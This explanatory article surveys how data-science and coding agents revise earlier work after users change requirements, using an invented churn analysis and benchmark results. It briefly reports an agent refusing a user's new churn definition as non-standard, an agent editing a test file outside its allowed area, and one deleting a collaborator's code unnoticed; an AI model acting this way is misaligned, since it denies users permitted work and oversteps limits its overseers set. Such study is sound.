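# Data-science agents and changed requirements: how they revise, or fail to revise, their earlier work

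## What a changed requirement asks of a data-science agent

A data-science agent is a language model that analyzes data by repeatedly writing code, running it, reading the output and choosing its next step, until it has a table, a fitted model or a report to hand over. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) distinguishes agents from assistants by who controls the sequence of steps. Someone using an assistant decides what happens next and how far to rely on each answer, while an agent chooses the order of its own actions. So a user who later changes a requirement may never have opened most of the files that the change affects.

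A program called the harness surrounds the model and supplies its tools, memory, instructions and limits. *IDA-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on analyses from Kaggle, a website where data scientists publish their work. Its harness gave the agent a Python session that kept its variables from one request to the next, at most 30 exchanges with the user, and 200 seconds for each piece of code. The agent's standing instructions included a rule never to repeat an earlier operation, such as reloading data already in memory. That rule saves time, but it can conflict with a request to redo something.

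Analysts call the usual series of steps a pipeline. In an invented example, an online shop wants to know which customers are likely to stop buying, or "churn". It gives an agent its order history, which ends on 30 June and covers 1,000 customers, all of whom first bought something more than a year earlier. The agent first cleans the data by removing duplicate orders and converting every amount to euros. Then it labels each customer as churned or not churned, which is what the model will learn to predict. The user has defined a churned customer as one with no purchase in the last 90 days, and 300 customers meet that definition. Next, the agent prepares the features, which are the facts about each customer that the model uses to make its prediction, such as the number of orders in the past year. The agent trains the model and writes a report that opens with a churn rate of 30%. An artefact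 is anything the agent has produced along the way that later steps may use, from the cleaned order table to the report.

Then the user writes back. "Churned" should mean 60 days without a purchase.

### Why the request changes midway

A late change like this can come from what the analysis reveals rather than from carelessness. Li and colleagues describe an expert who sets the limits for outliers, the extreme values that need special treatment, only after seeing the spread of the data. The expert could not have put those limits in the first request because they depended on information from the analysis. Similarly, the shop's user might have noticed in the first report that most customers who come back do so within two months.

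Li and colleagues also interviewed practitioners, including a company's finance chief, an economist, a clinical psychologist and a kidney specialist, and concluded that cleaning the data and building features depend most on personal judgement. For example, an indoor temperature above 50°C probably means a faulty sensor, but an analyst could either discard the reading or replace it with an average. The choice is partly arbitrary and can change the conclusions, so an analyst who has seen the effect of one option may well want to try the other.

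A handful of interviews is weak evidence of how often this happens, but surveys of the field describe the same back-and-forth. Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 systems in *LLM-Based Data Science Agents*. They call data-science work exploratory and note that analysts often return to earlier steps because of later findings. Testini and colleagues likewise find no fixed order of activities across projects.

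### Kinds of change

An extension adds to the earlier request. If the shop also wants the churn rate by country, nearly all of the agent's work remains correct. A correction fixes something that was wrong from the start, as when the user points out that the agent counted refunds as purchases. A new request conflicts with an earlier one when the agent cannot satisfy both, as with 90 days and 60 days.

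A user can also ask a temporary what-if ("what would the rate be at 30 days?") or ask for a return to an earlier version ("go back to 90 days"). In *LongDS-Bench*, a test of how well agents keep track of long analyses, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) define such requests by their effect on the default. An update becomes the new default for everything that follows. A what-if, which they call a counterfactual, applies only to the current request. In a rollback, the agent answers the request under an older version of the analysis. Users can combine these operations, for instance by going back to 90 days while keeping the breakdown by country. Restoring a folder of old files is therefore often the wrong way to go back. If, after the first 90-day report, the user corrected how refunds are treated, the agent should keep that correction when it goes back to 90 days.

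Requests with similar wording can require different actions. If a user says "Use 60 days," the agent should replace its saved labels, but if the user asks "what if we used 60 days?", it should leave them as they were.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, gives a general rule for conflicting instructions. A later instruction supersedes an earlier one at the same level of authority when it contradicts or overrides the earlier one or makes it irrelevant. Developers who build a product on the model rank above its users, so if the developer had fixed 90 days for every report, the user's later message would not change that.

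An active requirement is one in force now, not one that the user has replaced, withdrawn or only suggested. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) calls this "active intent" and gives the example of a purchase of four bags for $300. The user then suggests buying two bags instead. The correct answer is $150 if the user confirms the change and $300 if the user drops it, even though "two bags" appears in the conversation in both cases.

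### Three duties

After each of these changes, the agent must meet the new requirement, replace everything the change made outdated, and leave valid work alone. An artefact is outdated if it was right under an earlier requirement but is wrong under the active ones.

*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets nearly the same standard for software tasks. This benchmark changes the task or its environment while the agent is working. Some of the original requirements still apply after the change, while others lapse or new ones are added. To succeed, an agent must meet the current requirements and preserve work that is still valid. In some scenarios it must also gather new evidence, because test results from before the change describe code or data that have since changed. In a data analysis, the old model's accuracy score would be outdated in the same way.

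The importance of each duty depends on the change. An extension mostly requires new work and makes little of the old work outdated. With a what-if, the main risk is that the temporary answer overwrites something permanent. Changing the definition of churn from 90 days to 60 mostly requires replacing earlier work, because the definition comes near the start of the pipeline and much of the later work depends on it.

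### From 90 days to 60

In the invented shop, 420 customers made no purchase in the last 60 days. They are the 300 who had bought nothing for 90 days and another 120 who last ordered between 2 April and 1 May.

| Artefact | Under 90 days | Under 60 days | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders without duplicates | same | same | leave alone |
| Amounts in euros | same | same | leave alone |
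| Labels | 300 churned | 420 churned | recompute |
| Cut-off date for features | 1 April | 1 May | move |
| Features | from orders up to 1 April | from orders up to 1 May | recompute |
| Model and its accuracy score | fitted to the old labels | fitted to the new labels | retrain and test again |
| Churn rate in the report | 30% | 42% | replace |

The cut-off date is the easiest of these to miss, because the user never mentioned it. A model that predicts whether customers will buy in a given period must use only information from before it begins. With a 90-day definition the period starts on 2 April, so the features stop at 1 April, whereas with a 60-day definition they can run to 1 May. If the agent recomputes the labels but not the features, the code still runs, but the model misses a month of orders it could have used.

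The agent also has to discard the old accuracy score, even if the new one is similar. Guessing "not churned" for every customer would be right 70% of the time under the 90-day definition and 58% of the time under the 60-day definition. A model with 72% accuracy therefore beats that guess by only 2 points under the 90-day definition, but by 14 points under the 60-day one.

Removing duplicates and converting currencies, however, do not depend on how long a customer has been away. Rerunning those steps would do no harm if the result were the same, but rewriting them could introduce a regression, where a later edit breaks something that worked and that the user still requires.

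### How 30% ends up under a 60-day heading

Suppose the agent's first script saved the labels to a file and, as is common to save time, computes them only if that file doesn't exist. After the user's message, the agent changes the `churn_days` setting from 90 to 60 and reruns the whole pipeline, but the script loads the old 90-day labels. The report takes its wording from the setting and its rate from the labels, so its first line reads "Churned customers (no purchase in 60 days): 30%".

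The model is now worse than before the change. The script also works out the cut-off date from the setting, so the features run to 1 May, while the labels still describe the 90 days from 2 April. Orders placed in April therefore appear among the features, and any customer with an April order is "not churned" by the old definition, so the features contain part of the answer. The model's accuracy score will probably go up, and the user could easily take that as a sign that the change went well.

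This is a silent failure, a wrong result with no error message or other visible sign. Each line of code did what the agent wrote it to do.

### Refusals and coding errors

An agent has failed to revise when it leaves an outdated artefact in place or keeps using it, whether or not it tells the user. It refuses openly if, for example, it answers that 90 days is the usual standard in retail and that it will keep to it. In a safety refusal, by contrast, the model declines on the ground that carrying out the request would cause harm. OpenAI asks its models to obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for refusal or extra caution, and a request for a 60-day churn window almost certainly falls outside them. If the agent cannot make the change, perhaps because the shop has since deleted the order data, OpenAI asks it to say so explicitly and to follow the remaining instructions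 where it can. The user would then know that the old labels are still outdated.

In a coding error, the agent replaces the labels but calculates them incorrectly, for example by counting 60 days back from today's date when the data stop on 30 June. Too many customers then appear to have left, and the report might show a rate of 47%. The rate often helps identify the fault. A rate of 30% points to the old labels, while 47% fits neither definition and suggests a bug in the new calculation. A coding error needs new code, whereas for the saved label file it may be enough to delete the file and rerun the same code.

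Xu and colleagues separate these faults when they classify agents' wrong answers in data analysis. Coding errors have their own category. A state-management error occurs when the agent selects, updates or restores the wrong version of the analysis, and a cascade error occurs when the current step is correct but uses an earlier wrong result. The shop's report would involve both, because the agent would start with the wrong version of the labels and then correctly calculate their average.

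### Why old code gives no warning

When a programmer changes what a function accepts, code that still calls it in the old way often crashes, and the crash shows where to look. An outdated column of labels causes no crash. It holds 1,000 zeros and ones under either definition, with no missing or impossible values, and a model will train on it without an error. An automatic check that the rate in the report equals the average of the label column would also pass, because both come from the same outdated file. The user has no correct answer to compare with, having asked for the analysis in order to get one. The best clue is that the rate has not changed, which could be right only if no customer's last order fell between 2 April and 1 May, but noticing this requires remembering the old rate.

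*StateGuard* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in data agents generally, where an artefact can still run after the conditions it depends on have changed, and later steps then use it. One of its examples is an instruction to round figures to the nearest thousand, which stays in the conversation after later revisions have made it inconsistent with the rest. Notebook sessions, where much of this work happens, add to the difficulty. In the sessions that Xu and colleagues use, variables persist from one request to the next, so `labels` would hold the 90-day version until some code overwrote it, and any code that used the name would still run.

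Software can fail silently too, so the difference is one of degree. In one case from Huang and colleagues, an agent working on the web framework Django removed code that a collaborator had added during the task, and all 39 original tests still passed. The researchers found the loss because they had written a separate check for the collaborator's work. Somebody would have to write a similar check for the shop's labels, such as a count of customers without a purchase since 1 May, taken directly from the order table.

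## How often agents carry a change through a data analysis

On LongDS-Bench, Xu and colleagues' test of long data analyses, agents correctly answered 32% of the requests that changed a default and 22% of those that went back to an earlier version. But they got only 44% right when the user was setting up something new, so many of their errors may have little to do with revision.

In the shop example, an agent that reports the wrong churn rate after the switch to 60 days may have kept the old labels. It may also have misread the order table, which would make its 90-day rate wrong too, or accidentally dropped some customers ten requests earlier and never restored them. Only keeping the old labels is a failure to revise, but a test that checks only the final rate scores all three errors as zero. A low score can therefore result from a hard analysis, a long conversation, or the changed requirement.

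LongDS-Bench, which appeared in May 2026, introduces changes during long conversations. Half a year earlier, *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on altering existing database code to meet a new specification, without any conversation.

### How LongDS-Bench builds changes into a conversation

Xu and colleagues collected 256 public Kaggle notebooks, documents that mix code with its results. They ran the notebooks and kept the 77 that worked and had enough analytical depth. They turned three into conversations by hand and had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, convert the rest using those three as models. Reviewers with graduate training checked the drafts, and 68 conversations remained, containing 2,225 requests in six domains: business, education, geoscience, sports, social good and "community", which consists largely of surveys of data scientists.

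An average conversation has about 33 requests. Roughly 19 set up something new, such as a metric or a group of customers, 8.4 are updates, 6.6 are what-ifs and 5.8 are rollbacks. These add up to more than 33 because a single request can combine several operations. A typical request depends directly on about three earlier ones, the earliest of which is 11 requests back.

Late in building the benchmark, Xu and colleagues deleted many reminders from the requests, such as a restated filter or definition, then confirmed that each request still had only one correct answer. Many users probably write "the current markets" without saying again which markets those are, but a user who repeats the definitions would give the agent an easier task than this benchmark does.

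One of the conversations is a 36-request analysis of where Netflix has the best market opportunities. In request 1, the agent builds tables from the raw files. In request 2, it draws up an early list of candidate markets, with weights for the components of each market's score. Request 3 asks which components contribute most, and the agent should reuse the list and weights without recomputing them.

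Request 18 is a what-if. The agent has just scored the markets on long films, and the user wants to see the result with a different cut-off for film length, for this answer only. If the agent saves the new result under the old name, it answers request 18 correctly but may get a later question about long films wrong.

Request 24 combines two versions of the analysis. The user wants the top markets from request 23 with their scores from request 12, before the agent penalized markets that rely on a few directors, to see how much difference the penalty makes. If the agent restores everything from request 12, it gets the wrong markets. If it keeps everything current, it compares the penalized scores with themselves and finds no effect. If it overwrote the old scores when it added the penalty, it has to rebuild them. *GitHarness* (2026), a design for harnesses that face changing requirements, tries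 to avoid such rebuilding by resuming from a saved version of the work that fits the new request.

The agent may take up to 40 steps per request, and it earns a point only if every item the user asked for is correct. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, compares each answer with a reference answer. People who checked 450 of these gradings agreed with 93% of them. The grader had accepted a wrong answer in 22 of the disputed cases and rejected a right one in 9, so the published scores may be slightly too high.

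### Scores by model and by kind of change

These are the percentages of requests that each model answered correctly. The bottom row averages the five models.

| Model | All requests | New set-up | Update | What-if | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 48.5 | 52.4 | 41.1 | 36.7 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 43.5 | 46.8 | 35.0 | 28.9 | 20.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 41.6 | 44.2 | 31.0 | 31.5 | 21.1 |
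| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 39.7 | 43.0 | 30.1 | 26.4 | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 32.0 | 35.7 | 23.9 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Average | 41.0 | 44.4 | 32.2 | 28.5 | 22.2 |

Every model did best on new set-ups and worst on rollbacks, but the averages are uncertain because there were only 68 conversations. Xu and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 38% for updates and 23% to 35% for what-ifs, so it is unclear which is harder. The difference between new set-ups (38% to 51%) and rollbacks (17% to 29%) is much clearer. The intervals for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also overlap heavily, so these numbers are a poor basis for choosing between them.

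An agent can also get credit for an update it hasn't finished, because the grader checks only the answer to the current request, not the variables and files behind it. An agent could give the right 60-day churn rate while leaving the 90-day labels in a saved table, and it would lose no points until a later request used that table.

The subject of the analysis affected scores more than the choice of model did. GPT-5.4 scored 78% in education and 28% in business, a gap of 50 points, while the best and worst models were 16 points apart overall. Xu and colleagues attribute the low scores in business and geoscience to more complicated features and statistics, which would make those analyses hard even without any changes. The business conversations, which cover restaurant orders, taxi rides and card transactions, are the closest to the shop's churn analysis.

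The harness may matter too. On a sample of 12 conversations, GPT-5.4 scored 66% in Codex and 57% in the benchmark's standard harness. Codex also used a high reasoning setting, so the gain may not come from the harness. The 66% isn't comparable to scores on the full benchmark, because the sample was easier. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61% on the sample and 48% on all 68 conversations.

### Why later answers are worse

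Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points from the first tenth of a conversation to the last. Some decline would be likely even if the user never changed anything. For example, if a request depends on three earlier results, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting each piece of work right, it gets all four right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴), assuming the mistakes are independent. The earlier results also have their own dependencies, which lowers the figure further.

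Agents also took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a conversation than early on. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agents explored and checked less, which would leave early mistakes in place. That is plausible, but late requests may also need fewer steps because the tables already exist. Taking more steps did not reliably raise scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 170 steps per conversation and GPT-5.4 averaged 69, yet GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher.

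Xu and colleagues had Codex classify 3,207 wrong answers from 33 of the conversations. Their "long-horizon" category covers cascade errors, state-management errors, and context-memory errors, in which the agent forgets a rule that the user set earlier and did not repeat. Long-horizon errors made up 52% of the wrong answers from GPT-5.4 and 69% of those from Kimi K2.6. Cascade errors were the most common of the three types, and context-memory errors were the least common. Human annotators labelled 200 cases without seeing Codex's labels and agreed with Codex on 82% of them, so the percentages are approximate.

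Xu and colleagues conclude that agents fail mainly at keeping track of the analysis and less at coding or statistics. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a cascade counts as a long-horizon error whatever started it. If the agent joins two tables on the wrong column in request 2 and reuses the result in request 20, the error in request 20 counts as a cascade, even though it began as an ordinary coding mistake. The 52% and 69% figures therefore don't measure the share of failures caused by changed requirements. State-management errors are the closest category to failure to revise, but counting only those could miss some cases, because an outdated table that the agent should have replaced in request 10 may be counted as a cascade in request 15.

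In a further experiment with GPT-5.4, Xu and colleagues cleared all the agent's variables once during each conversation. The agent could still read the conversation, so it could rebuild what it needed. They compared its accuracy on the remaining requests with its accuracy on the same requests in a run without the reset. The reset lowered accuracy substantially where the uninterrupted run had answered more than 70% of those requests correctly, and raised it slightly where that run had answered fewer correctly.

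Xu and colleagues read this as a trade-off, because clearing the session removes wrong results as well as useful ones. The shop example fits this reading, since deleting the saved label file would have fixed the report. However, some of the pattern could be chance. Conversations that happened to go badly the first time would tend to go better on any second attempt, and those that happened to go well would tend to go worse. Repeating the conversations without a reset would show how much of the effect is due to chance.

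### Changing an existing pipeline in DAComp

Lei and colleagues test agents on larger codebases. In each of DAComp's 50 evolution tasks, the agent receives a specification of what should change and a working repository of SQL files, which contain the database queries that build a company's tables. Practising data engineers wrote the new requirements to resemble real business requests, including revised metrics, different time windows and changes to the columns in the source data.

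One task begins with a repository for sales data from Salesforce, a program companies use to manage their customers. The company in the task can't tell what it costs to win and keep each sale. The new specification requires the agent to divide travel, marketing and labour costs among sales and compare them with revenue. The reference solution changes four files and adds columns for costs, returns and risk to the main sales table.

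Almost everything in this example is an addition, and most of the old figures would stay correct, so it is closer to adding a churn rate by country than to replacing 90 days with 60. Lei and colleagues say they favour changes that don't break existing uses of the data, such as adding a column or a new version of a metric alongside the old one. An agent could do well on many such tasks without being good at finding and replacing outdated work. The agent also starts from someone else's code, so the tasks don't test whether it would treat its own earlier choices differently.

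A task's main score takes account of how the tables depend on one another. A table earns credit only if its contents match the reference and every table upstream of it has also earned credit. In symbols, with *m*(*j*) equal to 1 if table *j* matches and 0 if it does not:

*s*(*j*) = *m*(*j*) × the product of *s*(*k*) over every table *k* upstream of *j*

The cascading failure score is the weighted percentage of tables that earn credit. A more lenient component score checks each table using correct inputs, so that one mistake doesn't also count against the tables that depend on it.

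Suppose the shop kept four equally weighted tables: cleaned orders, monthly revenue, churn labels and churn by country. Monthly revenue and the churn labels are computed from the cleaned orders, and churn by country is computed from the labels. If the agent's only mistake is leaving the 90-day labels in place, the component score is 75, because only the labels are wrong when every table has correct inputs. The cascading failure score is 50, because the wrong labels also make churn by country wrong.

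For the evolution tasks, Lei and colleagues count a repository as a success if its cascading failure score is at least 80. A repository with twelve equally weighted tables could therefore pass with two of them outdated or otherwise wrong, provided that no other table depended on them.

### Changing a pipeline against building one

DAComp also has 30 tasks in which the agent builds a repository from scratch. The two middle columns give the average cascading failure score, and the last column gives the percentage of evolution tasks that succeeded.

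| Model | Build from scratch | Change existing | Successful changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30.8 | 38.8 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7 | 24.0 | 8 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 23.6 | 27.1 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 22.3 | 24.1 | 10 |
| o3 | 15.1 | 24.4 | 6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.4 | 12.4 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.3 | 15.9 | 2 |

GPT-5 succeeded on 10 of the 50 evolution tasks. The paper labels this measure SR@8, which suggests that a task counts as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds. If so, a single run would succeed less often. These models are also old. GPT-5 is an earlier version of GPT-5.4, which Xu and colleagues tested, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current model would score.

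Six of the seven models scored higher on changing a repository than on building one. This doesn't show that changes are easy, because the tasks differ in other ways. An evolution task involves about a dozen files, compared with around 40 for building from scratch, and the agent starts with code that already works. However, the agent gets less guidance for an evolution task, with instructions averaging 6,500 tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word), compared with about 31,000 for building.

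The types of error are more informative than the totals. GPT-5 had a calculation error rate of 29% when changing a repository, down from 41% when building one. But its rate of missing columns rose from 0.3% to 10%, and its rate of missing SQL from 5% to 12%. All six models in this comparison left out more columns when changing a repository than when building one.

Lei and colleagues attribute GPT-5's missing SQL to difficulty working out which files a change affects. If they are right, it is the same difficulty as noticing that a 60-day definition also moves the cut-off date for features. But Qwen3-Coder left out less SQL in evolution tasks than in building tasks. The shorter instructions for evolution tasks could also explain some omissions. An agent that builds a repository receives a detailed contract for its tables and columns, and it may leave fewer out for that reason alone.

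A column may also be missing because the agent failed to add a new one, or because it deleted an old one that the company still needed, which would be a regression. The error rates combine these cases.

Lei and colleagues stress how errors spread from one table to the next. When GPT-5 built from scratch, 30% of its results had calculation errors inherited from upstream and only 10% had errors of their own. In the evolution tasks, the rates were 15% and 14%, so when making changes, GPT-5 got new calculations wrong about as often as it inherited wrong ones. Edits of medium length were the hardest. Lei and colleagues explain that small edits are often trivial and very large ones often repeat a simple pattern, while those in between contain most of the difficult business logic.

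Inherited errors can still badly distort later results. In one evolution example, a source table lists the same advertising account twice as "current". The next table joins each copy to the account's spending, so 10,000 becomes 20,000. A summary for executives then shows total spending of 35,000 instead of 25,000, and average spending per account of 17,500 instead of 12,500. These amounts are plausible, and nothing in the summary indicates that there is a duplicate two tables upstream.

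### Other tests with changing requests

What the user wants doesn't always change during a long conversation about data. Xu and colleagues point out that in some earlier benchmarks, including Li and colleagues' IDA-Bench, the later messages mostly clarify the task or guide the agent through it. An agent can do well on these benchmarks by following each message in turn, without restoring an old version.

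*EvoCode-Bench* (2026) comes closer, with 26 programming tasks that unfold over 5 to 15 rounds. It labels each round as an extension, a correction, a conflict or a combination of these. The tasks cover nine fields, including data engineering, running machine-learning models in production, compilers and security. That is about three tasks per field on average, which is too few to say how well agents revise data pipelines in particular.

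*Chat2Workflow* (2026) has agents build visual workflows, diagrams of connected steps that a computer can run, and then modify them over two to four rounds of requests. It does not test data analysis. For most models, workflow quality fell as the changes accumulated, though more slowly in later rounds. GPT-5.2 appeared to improve slightly in round three, but only because the tasks with two rounds had dropped out of the average. Any comparison of early and late rounds therefore needs to follow the same tasks. LongDS-Bench partly avoids this problem by measuring position as a fraction of each conversation, so that every conversation has a first tenth and a last tenth.

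### Separating difficulty, length and change

Data work is hard for agents even with a single, fixed request. *DataClawEval* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 100 data-engineering tasks derived from production code. The tasks involve neither a long conversation nor a changed requirement, yet the best model scored 74.9 out of 100. That score combines the correctness of the output with marks for good working habits, such as inspecting the data first, so it isn't comparable with the scores from DAComp or LongDS-Bench.

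DAComp also removes the long conversation, though the agent may still need many steps. It can't separate the difficulty of the new pipeline from the difficulty of changing the old one. To separate them, an agent would have to produce the same final repository twice, once from the old code and once from an empty folder. Even then, the difference in results would mix two effects, because old code can help the agent by providing most of the answer or mislead it by containing parts that no longer apply.

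In LongDS-Bench, difficulty, length and change occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Conversations accumulate changes as they get longer, so the fall of nearly 47 points could come from the length or the changes. The scores by kind of change may also partly reflect position in the conversation, because a rollback needs earlier work to return to, whereas a new set-up can come at any point.

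Updates scored 12 points lower than new set-ups, but the effect of changing a requirement could be smaller or larger than this gap. It could be smaller because updates may come later or involve harder calculations. It could be larger because mishandled updates may also lower the baseline score for new set-ups. For example, if an agent mishandles an update in request 8, a new set-up in request 20 may fail as a result.

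*EvoCode-Bench* and *Chat2Workflow* have the same limitation, since each new round makes the conversation longer as well as changing the task.

To isolate the effect of the change, a researcher would have to stop an agent partway through an analysis, save its files, variables and conversation, and continue twice from that point, once with the new requirement and once without it. The old answer would also have to be wrong under the new requirement, or an agent could ignore the change and still pass. Huang and colleagues choose their software changes so that ignoring one can make an otherwise successful run fail. LongDS-Bench already has much of what a similar test for data analysis would need, because every request comes with reference code. A researcher could use that code to load correct tables just before request 24 of the Netflix analysis, then ask for the top markets' scores with the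 director penalty in one run and without it in the other. Neither earlier mistakes nor the length of the conversation could then explain a difference between the runs.

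## Testing an agent with and without a change

Huang and colleagues run this kind of comparison on software tasks, none of which is a data analysis. Their benchmark, SWE-Shift, appeared in October 2026 and has 120 scenarios based on 23 starting points from 17 public code repositories. Each scenario takes an ordinary task, such as fixing a bug in a Python library, and adds one change to it.

### One saved state, two runs

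The agent works on the original task for a set number of actions. The test program then saves the agent's state, including its tools and settings, and resumes from it twice, once without the change (the "clean" run) and once with it (the "shifted" run). Each run may use up to a million tokens.

These two runs are matched continuations. They share everything up to the split, so any mistake the agent made before then is present in both. Two runs started separately could already differ before the change arrived.

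A clean run must meet the original requirements, and a shifted run must meet the updated ones. Failing any check fails the whole run. The shifted run can also include extra checks, such as whether the agent looked at the current state of the project after the change and before its first edit. An agent that wrote the right code without looking would fail, so stricter marking explains part of any gap between the two runs.

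Before testing any agent, Huang and colleagues tried prepared solutions on each scenario. A solution that ignored the change had to pass the clean checks and fail the shifted ones. Two solutions that handled the change in different ways had to pass, so that the checks wouldn't accept only one kind of repair.

### GPT-6 Astra's results

The change can arrive at any of nine points in each scenario, which gives 1,080 pairs of runs for each of the 17 systems tested. A system is a model with its harness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running in the Codex app, had the highest clean success.

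| Measure | What it counts | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success | clean runs that succeed | 67.35% |
| Shifted success | shifted runs that succeed | 24.79% |
| Paired success | pairs in which both runs succeed, plus credit for finishing early | 20.34% |
| Retention rate | of the pairs whose clean run succeeds, those whose shifted run also succeeds | 30.20% |

The retention rate is the most direct measure of what the change did, because it leaves out tasks that the agent would have failed anyway. Out of every 100 pairs, Astra succeeded in both runs in about 20 and only in the clean run in 47. It failed both in 28. Dividing the 20.34 by the 67.35 gives the retention rate. (These are weighted pairs, because each of the 12 kinds of change counts equally.)

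In the remaining 4 or 5 pairs, Astra failed the clean run and succeeded in the shifted one. The change may have made some of those tasks easier, but chance is also a likely explanation. A language model's output varies from run to run, so two clean runs from the same saved state can end differently. Some of the 47 lost pairs would likewise have failed on a second try without any change. Huang and colleagues list this randomness as a limitation. If a second clean run succeeded in only 85% of the pairs where the first one did, it would be fairer to compare Astra's 30% with 85% than with 100%.

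The credit for finishing early applies when an agent completes the task before the change is due. The test program then never introduces the change, and the pair counts towards paired success if the finished work passes its checks. The pair doesn't count as retained, because the agent never faced the change. The credit made no visible difference for Astra, since 30.20% of 67.35% already comes to 20.34%, its paired success. By the same calculation, it made a difference of less than one percentage point for each of the other systems. The credit explains why MiniMax-M3 has a higher paired success (6.20%) than shifted success (5.97%).

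All 17 systems did worse with the change, but the retention rate does not rank them by ability. Kimi K2.6 had the highest retention, 34.63%, but succeeded in only 20.50% of runs without the change. An agent that solves few tasks probably solves the easy ones, and those may also be the easiest to finish after a change. Kimi K2.6 succeeded in both runs for 7% of pairs, compared with 20% for Astra.

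### When the change arrives

The strongest systems did worse when the change came later. Huang and colleagues compared changes at the last three of the nine points with changes at the first three. Paired success was 20 percentage points lower at the late points for Astra, 15 lower for Claude Fable 5.1, and about 12 lower for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Some weaker systems did slightly better with late changes, including GLM-5.3-Flash, whose paired success was 3 percentage points higher.

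When a change comes late, the agent has a longer conversation behind it and less work left to do, and the test can't separate the effects of the two. Huang and colleagues chose the points at which the change arrives by taking a reference solution, keeping only the steps before the first one that the change could affect, and dividing those into tenths. The ninth point is therefore nine-tenths of the way through the preparation, which is earlier than 90% of the way through the whole job. In most of the 24 cases that they describe in detail, the agent had read the relevant code but had not yet edited anything when the change arrived.

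This limits what we can learn from the results about outdated artefacts. An agent that has read some code and made a plan has to give up the plan. The shop's agent had already saved labels, trained a model and written a report, and it would have had to find and replace all of them. A change at that stage could do more damage than any shown in these figures.

### Changed requirements among other changes

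Only three of the 12 kinds of change concern what the agent is asked to do. In the others, a user or collaborator edits the code, a running process restarts, a tool's login expires, or a test result turns out to be from an earlier version of the project. Astra's 30.20% is an average over all 12 kinds.

No system had any paired success on changes to tools and sessions or on outdated evidence, and only one had any on changes to running processes. These three categories carry a quarter of the weight in the headline figure. Without them, Astra's paired success would average 27% instead of 20%.

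Some of the zeros also reflect how an agent worked more than what it produced. In one scenario about outdated evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol had to add a software package to scikit-learn's version report. It reconnected to the current source of evidence and made the correct edit, which passed the task check. The run still failed because the agent never fetched the evidence again.

The three kinds that matter most here are disclosed constraints, corrective feedback and revised goals. A disclosed constraint was part of the goal all along, but the agent could not see it until partway through. Corrective feedback shows that something the agent believed or wrote was wrong. A revised goal replaces part of the original request, so it is the closest match to changing 90 days to 60.

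Disclosed constraints were hard for nearly every system. Thirteen of the 17 had zero paired success, while Claude Fable 5.1 reached 16.20% and Astra 14.90%. However, some scenarios require the agent to look up the current requirements, which is harder than being told about them. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol was changing how the mathematics library SymPy displays Greek symbols, and it finished without ever checking the requirements. When a user types "use 60 days" into the conversation, the agent doesn't have to look up that requirement.

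Huang and colleagues plot the rates for corrective feedback and revised goals but don't discuss them. They do describe two GPT-5.6 Sol runs for each of the three kinds of change, and all six shifted runs failed.

The two runs with corrective feedback failed for different reasons. One was another version of the scikit-learn task, in which a reviewer asked for the new package to appear directly after scikit-learn in the list. The agent put it there but also edited a test file outside the area it was allowed to change. That edit alone made the run a failure, though many users would have accepted the result. The other run involved Fluentd, a program that collects log messages. The reviewer wanted quieter warnings about connections that close during shutdown, while keeping the rule that an unconfirmed delivery counts as failed. The agent quietened the warnings but broke the rule, a real regression.

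When the goals were revised, the agent adopted each new goal but carried it out incompletely. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, can search for duplicated passages. The original task was to turn off this search when a setting is zero, and the revised goal was to skip reading the files as well. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the reading, but the program still compared passages. In the other case, on the documentation tool Sphinx, the agent added the requested reuse of earlier results but lost an inherited entry.

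However, GPT-5.6 Sol also failed the clean run in both of these cases, so although they illustrate failure after a revised goal, they can't show that the revision caused it. In both corrective-feedback cases, the clean run succeeded, so the change is a much better explanation for those failures.

In a follow-up with five systems, Huang and colleagues varied the number of tokens allowed after the split. Raising the limit helped only up to a point, and going from four million to 16 million added less than 0.3 points to paired success. In another follow-up, they told the same systems that something had changed, showed them the current state, and removed the conversation from before the change. Together these steps added 6 to 9 points, but paired success stayed below 18%. Removing the old conversation helped most for four of the five systems.

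### Whether the new task is harder in itself

An agent can fail a shifted run because the new requirement would be difficult even if it were given at the start. In Pylint, for example, skipping all file reading is harder than turning off one search. To check, a researcher can start a fresh run with the final requirement. If the agent fails that run too, the late change is not the main problem.

*SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related comparison on five software tasks, using several conversations that end with the same requirements. One conversation states the requirements directly. In another, the user asks for the old behaviour and then replaces it, and in a third, the user makes a temporary request and then withdraws it. A fourth repeats the requirements, and a fifth spreads them over several messages. The agent reads the whole conversation before it writes any code.

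Agents succeeded 78.8% of the time with the direct version and 78.7% with the other four, so on average the user's route to the request made almost no difference. But in 100 cases an agent succeeded with the direct version and finished running the other four, and in 35 of those it failed at least one of the four. Wu and colleagues conclude that a stable average can hide failures that depend on how the user arrived at the request. In one of their examples, the agent kept a behaviour that the user had explicitly replaced.

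The figure of 35 is less striking than it looks because an agent had four chances to fail. If it had a 90% chance of success each time, regardless of the wording, it would fail at least once 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). Wu and colleagues included reworded and lengthened versions of the direct request to help distinguish such effects.

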